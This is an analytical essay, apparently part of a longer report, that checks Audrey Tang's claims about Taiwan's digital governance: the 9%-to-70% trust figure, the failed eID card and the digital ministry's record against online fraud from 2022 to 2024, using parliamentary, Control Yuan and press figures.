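In *Let's Stop Calling Taiwan a "Digital Democracy"* (2022), Sam Robbins, a project coordinator at the Open Culture Foundation who took part in g0v, objects to how people abroad describe Taiwan. He argues that every democracy is now digital to some extent, so the label "digital democracy" reveals little about how a government uses technology, which could be for surveillance or for public participation. He prefers "open government", which implies transparency, participation and accountability, and wants more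 attention to failed projects. He notes that vTaiwan had few successes like the Uber case because the system is complicated and needs a lot of public input.

Robbins mainly criticizes admirers who focus on the software, not Tang's work as a whole. He praises the participation officers and says that the most impressive things about Taiwan are often not digital. The straw case fits his criticism, since a day of conversation with manufacturers mattered more than any website.

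He cites the electronic identity card as a policy that looked impressive but went wrong. Lai Ching-te, now Taiwan's president, was premier when the government planned the card in 2018. Biometric Update's *Taiwan counts cost of failed digital ID program, awaits data protection body* reports that the government halted the project in 2021 after the public raised technical and security concerns. It had already awarded the contracts by then, and suppliers sought more than NT$1 billion. They settled in January 2024 for NT$280 million (about US$8.9 million).

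The card was not Tang's project. She was in the cabinet when the government planned and halted it, but she did not head a ministry until 2022, and neither Robbins nor Biometric Update connects her with it. Still, the case counts against the broader claim that Taiwan had learned to consult early. The government considered digital policy best suited to consultation, yet it gave way to public objections to the card only after it had signed contracts.

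### Did trust rise from 9% to 70%?

Tang often presents rising trust as the result of this work. In another 2025 interview on archive.tw, she said that President Ma's approval rating was 9% in 2014 and that approval of President Tsai's administration was over 70% by 2020, "after a hundred or so of such collaborative meetings".

Both figures measure approval rather than trust, and someone can trust the civil service but dislike the president. They also concern two leaders from rival parties, so part of the rise may reflect voters replacing an unpopular president. The number of meetings is also too high, since the officers had handled only 60 cases by January 2020 and held 80 meetings by December 2020.

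The years in between are a bigger problem for the claim. Tang described them to Haddock:

| Period | Approval, according to Tang | Consultation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9% (Ma) | vTaiwan was just starting |
| First years of Tsai's government, from 2016 | Around the 30s, then slightly lower | vTaiwan took up seven topics in 2017, and participation officers began work |
| 2020 | Over 70% (Tsai) | Officers did more communicating than deliberating |

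Approval fell during the disputes over labour and pensions, while the officers were taking up two cases a month, and it was high in 2020, when they were deliberating less. This suggests that consultation wasn't driving approval. Consultation might have kept the earlier fall from being worse, but these figures can't show that.

The pandemic is a much better explanation for the 70%. By Tang's account, Taiwan recorded seven deaths in the first year and locked down no city. Tang contributed to that response. Ho reports that her intervention led the health ministry to release data on where people could get masks, which g0v programmers turned into apps showing the supply in real time. But Tang told Haddock that health officials set the goals and the volunteers worked on carrying them out fairly. Robbins thinks that even the mask map probably mattered less to Taiwan's success than many accounts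 imply.

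## Did the digital ministry fail against online fraud under Tang?

Fraud rose sharply while Tang ran the digital ministry, but other parts of the government held most of the powers to fight it. Police recorded 24,724 fraud cases in 2021, 29,509 in 2022 and 37,984 in 2023, and reported losses grew from NT$5.6 billion to NT$8.9 billion. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, gives these figures in its study *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討* (2024). Tang became digital minister in late August 2022, so the 2023 figures count most against her.

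### The complaints in parliament

Opposition legislators questioned Tang about fraud within months of the ministry's opening. On 8 March 2023, Hung Meng-kai of the Kuomintang (KMT) and Chiu Hsien-chih of the New Power Party asked how she would stop scam calls, the Taipei Times reported. Tang was considering having phone companies show a warning beside suspicious numbers and having the government encourage people to install filtering apps such as Whoscall. She wanted to consult the companies and other agencies before deciding.

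A year later, on 7 March 2024, the KMT's Lu Ming-che told Tang that her ministry had failed to curb fraud. Lu cited the rise of about 30% between 2022 and 2023 and said victims recovered losses in only 13.9% of cases. Tang replied that the police anti-fraud hotline no longer listed any e-commerce platform as high-risk. She attributed the rise to generative AI, which she said let one person impersonate more than 100 people at a time, according to the Taipei Times.

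Legislators made the complaint more sharply in a resolution requiring the ministry to report quarterly on its work against scams. The ministry's first quarterly report, from April 2024, quotes the resolution in full. Fraud cases had risen 21% in January to May, to 13,363, and the legislators wrote that the ministry had no presence in the fight and kept describing its role as technical support. They cited an online poll in which 81% of respondents were dissatisfied with the digital ministry, the worst result for any ministry. They also counted mentions in the national anti-fraud plan: 127 for the Interior Ministry, 99 for the Justice Ministry and 10 for the digital ministry.

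The January to May period must be in 2023, because the resolution describes version 1.5 of the plan as new and the cabinet approved that version in May 2023. The quoted text does not name the legislator who proposed the resolution or a party.

The case count is the resolution's strongest evidence. Police recorded about 2,700 cases a month from January to May 2023, and that rose to about 3,500 a month from June to December. The poll is much weaker evidence, because the resolution gives no pollster, sample size or question, and people who answer online polls usually choose to take part. Yeh (2023), in *Teacher Wang, Po-Chi in an interview with Xin Media*, reported that a foundation's survey from the same spring found more than 50% dissatisfied with the whole government's fight against fraud. The two questions differed, so the survey can't correct the poll's 81% figure, but it suggests that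 public dissatisfaction went well beyond one ministry.

The word count mostly measures how the cabinet divided the work. The Interior Ministry runs the police and served as the plan's secretariat, so its name was bound to come up often. A ministry with a few tasks could do all of them well and still get only ten mentions. The count does support the narrower criticism that, after eight months, the digital ministry still had a small share of a job the public expected it to do.

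In its review of the 2024 budget, parliament pressed the telecoms regulator as well as Tang's ministry, ordering the National Communications Commission to explain within a month how it would reduce telecoms fraud. In early 2024, Huang Kuo-chang of the Taiwan People's Party took his complaint to the premier, saying that fraud had averaged 2,219 cases a month before the government formed its "national anti-fraud team" and 3,541 after it opened a dedicated anti-fraud office, BlockTempo reported.

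Some later attacks concern work done after Tang left. In October 2024, Wang Shih-chien, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, called the ministry useless and said the government might as well scrap its anti-fraud app. According to a reply on the fact-checking site Cofacts, the ministry developed the reporting website in that dispute after 20 May 2024, the day Tang left office.

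### The budget and the foreign trips

In August 2023 the Taipei city councillor Lee Yen-hsiu said that the Ministry of Digital Affairs had a large budget but had achieved little beyond online platforms and subsidy schemes. TVBS News' *MODA faces criticism as one-year mark approaches* (2023) put the budget at NT$21.7 billion. That is at least 45% higher than the ministry's own figures, which are NT$13.6 billion for 2023 and NT$14.9 billion for 2024.

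The KMT legislator Li Kuei-min objected to the ministry's foreign travel, which came to 609 days over more than 23 trips and cost NT$14.08 million, about 0.1 percent of the 2023 budget. The ministry was not yet a year old, so the 609 days must combine the time of several travellers. Li also questioned the time spent away from Taiwan, which is a fair concern to raise with a minister, but these totals don't separate Tang's days from those of her officials.

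### Who was responsible for what

The cabinet issued its first anti-fraud plan on 15 July 2022, six weeks before the digital ministry opened. The plan divided the work into four parts, each with a coordinating body, and version 1.5 kept this structure.

| Part of the plan | Coordinating body |
|---|---|
| Teaching the public to recognise scams | Interior Ministry |
| Blocking scams by phone and online | National Communications Commission |
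| Stopping the movement of stolen money | Financial Supervisory Commission |
| Investigation and prosecution | Justice Ministry |

Within these parts, the digital ministry led three tasks: the security of e-commerce companies, third-party payments (firms that collect money on behalf of sellers) and game points (prepaid credit for online games). It also helped other bodies with their tasks. The ministry noted in an April 2023 report to parliament that the communications commission was responsible for stopping scam web pages and that three other ministries dealt with fake one-page shops. The digital ministry did not become a coordinating body until the next version of the cabinet's plan, *新世代打擊詐欺策略行動綱領 2.0* (行政院, 2025), nine months after Tang left.

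Fraudulent advertising on social media was outside Tang's authority for nearly all of her term because the economics ministry regulated the large advertising platforms. Tang told legislators in March 2024 that the economics ministry had agreed to hand over this power, and the Control Yuan dates the transfer to 15 April, five weeks before she left office.

This division matters because investment scams, which often begin with an advertisement, caused the largest losses. In 2023 they accounted for 11,775 cases and NT$5.4 billion, about 60% of all reported losses. The Taipei Times reported that police asked social media companies to take down about 50,000 investment advertisements between June and December that year, and that 81% of them impersonated well-known stock market experts and financial advisers.

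Tang's ministry had more direct responsibility for the "instalment" scam, which produced 7,351 cases and losses of NT$940 million in 2023. Criminals steal order records from poorly protected online shops, then phone the customers, posing as the shop. They say that a billing error will lead to repeated charges unless the customer follows their instructions at a cash machine or buys game points. Because the scam involved two of the ministry's three tasks, it is a fairer test of Tang's performance than the national fraud total.

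### Why fraud was rising

The Control Yuan traces the problem to well before the ministry existed. Telephone and online fraud peaked at nearly 20,000 cases in 2008, fell to 6,355 in 2013 after a crackdown, then climbed to a record 20,958 in 2023. The watchdog concluded that the government had not finished the reforms it began after the 2008 peak, and that its laws and regulation then lagged behind the spread of digital services. It also cited the pandemic, which brought economic uncertainty as people came to depend more on their phones and online commerce.

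Generative AI does not appear in that summary of causes. It may well have helped scammers in 2023, as Tang said, but the surge began before generative AI tools were in wide use. Prosecutors' new telephone and online fraud cases nearly doubled in 2021, from 50,239 to 98,256.

The Control Yuan, the government watchdog, noted that although the cabinet had strengthened its plan twice within a year, the situation was still not encouraging in May 2024, the month Tang left. The digital ministry shares the blame for slow regulation after it opened, but most of the delay the Control Yuan describes happened before then.

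### What the ministry achieved with the powers it had

Tang's best evidence concerns game points. Scammers told victims to buy points at a convenience store and send them the codes, which worked much like cash. The ministry pressed companies to add one-time passwords. According to its May 2023 report to parliament, companies also began holding points for 48 hours before releasing them to a game account that April, and set up a website where victims could freeze points they had bought.

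Tang told parliament that game-point fraud had fallen from more than 1,200 cases a month to 200, according to *Digital minister touts anti e-commerce fraud measures*, a notice from Taiwan's European business chamber (ECCT). The first quarterly report gives a steeper fall, from a 2023 peak of 1,600 a month to a little over 100 in March 2024. Both comparisons start from a bad period, but a fall of more than 80% is too large to dismiss. A count of crimes is also more valuable than a count of the ministry's actions. Fraud as a whole was still growing, so some scammers probably moved their victims to other ways of paying.

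The ministry promoted e-commerce parcel labels that replace a customer's phone number with a code that expires after delivery. The Taipei Times reported that Momo, friDay and Books.com.tw were using the codes by November 2023, and five large companies had adopted them by the end of March 2024. The ministry said police were referring fewer cases involving online shops from July 2023 onwards, but did not say how many fewer.

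The ministry's fines for companies that leaked customers' data were small. The Control Yuan records fines of NT$200,000 for the shopping platform Shopee and NT$100,000 for the retailer Eslite. By March 2024 the ministry had looked into 57 companies over suspected leaks and closed 54 of the cases, two of them after a fine. The law was partly to blame, and in May 2023 parliament raised the maximum fine to NT$15 million for companies that fail to fix their security. Still, enforcement against these companies was within Tang's power, so its weakness is a better reason to criticize her than the number of times a plan mentioned her ministry.

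The ministry set up a register of third-party payment firms and asked the financial regulator to have banks refuse "virtual accounts" to firms that did not join. Virtual accounts are account numbers that a bank generates for individual payments, and they made up 59% of the accounts that banks flagged as suspicious in 2022. By the end of March 2024, 84 firms had applied, of which 40 had passed and nine had failed. The register closed a gap, but the ministry gave no figure for the fraud it prevented.

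The ministry's most visible measure was 111, a short number that government bodies use to send text messages. Anyone who receives a message from 111 can trust that it is official. The service began on 28 September 2023 and had sent more than 7.45 million messages by the end of March 2024, though this figure does not show how many people avoided a scam. The Control Yuan found that only 67% of government agencies were using 111 in May 2024, mostly because the others still had contracts with other senders. People therefore could not assume that a message was fake just because it claimed to be from the government and came from another number.

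The same problem affects the figures for blocked websites. Under a system run by the Taiwan Network Information Center, internet providers stop translating a scam site's name into its address, so browsers can't find it. The digital ministry's March 2024 report to parliament, *第11屆第1會期業務報告*, counts 2,975 blocked domains in 2021 and 2022 together, and 38,340 from 2023 to January 2024. Part of the increase came from widening the policy to let police and prosecutors request urgent blocks. Each block protects people who would otherwise have reached the site, but scammers can register a new name, and a year with more scam sites will also produce more blocks.

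International calls into Taiwan, a common channel for scammers, fell by 82% between May 2023 and April 2024 after the communications commission introduced blocking and voice warnings. The Control Yuan considered this the most successful measure against scam channels so far. Tang's ministry had helped other agencies plan defences against phone scams, but the commission directed the work.

The ministry seems to have had little research capacity of its own. A security official accused it of cutting staff who analysed online messages. The ministry denied this in *The moda Actively Supervises NICS to Strengthen Anti-Fraud Measures*, which said that the team responsible "employed two people last year, and one person left". Tang chaired the institute that ran the team. Even if the denial was correct, the team was very small for work that the ministry described as a priority.

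### The March 2024 deliberation and the two laws

Tang also responded by involving the public in designing new rules. In March 2024, for example, about 450 people joined a deliberation on fraudulent advertisements. In an interview on archive.tw, Tang said, "We translated those ideas into law", and named two acts.

A revision of the Electronic Signatures Act took effect in May 2024. It confirmed the legal effect of digital signatures, which platforms can use to check who is placing an advertisement. Tang said that her side also offered a draft of the anti-fraud act that month. Parliament passed that act on 16 July, eight weeks after she left the ministry. The act requires advertising platforms to make advertisers use their real names, to remove fraudulent advertisements within a set time and to publish transparency reports.

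The deliberation probably strengthened these ideas more than it created them. Parliament had already amended the securities law in May 2023 to require real names on online investment advertisements and to make platforms share liability for victims' losses in some cases. Tang's report to parliament in early March 2024 also included a plan to require digital signatures for such advertisements. The 450 participants may have given the government more confidence to extend these rules to other advertising. As with vTaiwan, no law obliged the government to follow their advice.

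Tang therefore deserves some credit for preparing the two laws. The anti-fraud act also depended on the legislature to pass it and on later ministers to enforce it. By June 2024 Tang's successor, Huang Yen-nun, had made fighting fraud the first of the ministry's three priorities, according to *The Budget Performance of Digital Infrastructure Projects*, a ministry statement.

### Did impersonation advertisements fall by 94%?

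Tang has made two versions of this claim. In the interview about the two laws, she said that impersonation scam advertisements fell by more than 94% within 12 months of the anti-fraud act taking effect. In another conversation on archive.tw, she said that deepfake impersonation scams fell by more than 94% in 2025 and that the problem was "close to solved". Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because a scam may begin with a phone call or a private message instead of an advertisement.

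| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation advertisements the ministry detected | 38,139 a week (2024 peak) | About 670 a week (June 2026) | Down 98% |
| Reported investment scams | Over 175 a day (August 2024) | 86.7 a day (July 2025) | Down about half |
| All reported fraud cases | 19,000 a month (2024 average) | 15,000 a month (July 2025) | Down about a fifth |

The first row, from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, makes Tang's figure for advertisements believable. But the ministry measured the fall from the worst week of 2024, which makes it look larger than a comparison with an average week would. It can also count only what its scanning finds. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026). That is an average of nearly 90,000 a week at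 one company, more than twice the ministry's peak count for impersonation. Meta's total includes other kinds of scam and doesn't show a trend, so it doesn't contradict the 98% fall. It does suggest that the ministry detects only part of the problem.

The other two rows, which the Taipei Times reported in August 2025, are closer to what matters to the public. Investment scams fell a lot, but by nowhere near 94%. (The monthly totals clearly use a broader count than the older police figures, which averaged about 3,200 a month in 2023, so nobody should compare the two.)

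Most of the fall in investment scams came between December 2024 and early March 2025. They dropped from 186 a day to 90, while other scams fell from 314 to 250, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025). If the government counted cases the same way in July 2025, the total had risen again by then, from about 340 a day to about 480, with investment scams almost unchanged. Other kinds of fraud would then account for the increase, as one would expect if some scammers had changed methods.

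Platforms did not always comply willingly. Tang has said the government had not fined Facebook since the law was introduced because the company was working to remove scams. In 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million on 22 May and NT$15 million on 30 June for failing to disclose who was behind advertisements on Facebook. Tang had left office a year earlier, so her successor deserves the credit for enforcing the law.

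The newest data on scams outside advertising are mixed. The Taipei Times reported that Gogolook, the company behind Whoscall, counted about 25 million scam calls and texts in Taiwan in 2025, 37% fewer than the year before. But in a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA, 2026), 82% of respondents in Taiwan said they had encountered investment scams and 81% shopping scams. Gogolook sells fraud protection, and the survey figures count people who encountered a scam, which is much less serious than losing money to one. Even so, "close to solved" fairly describes only the impersonation advertisements that the ministry can detect.
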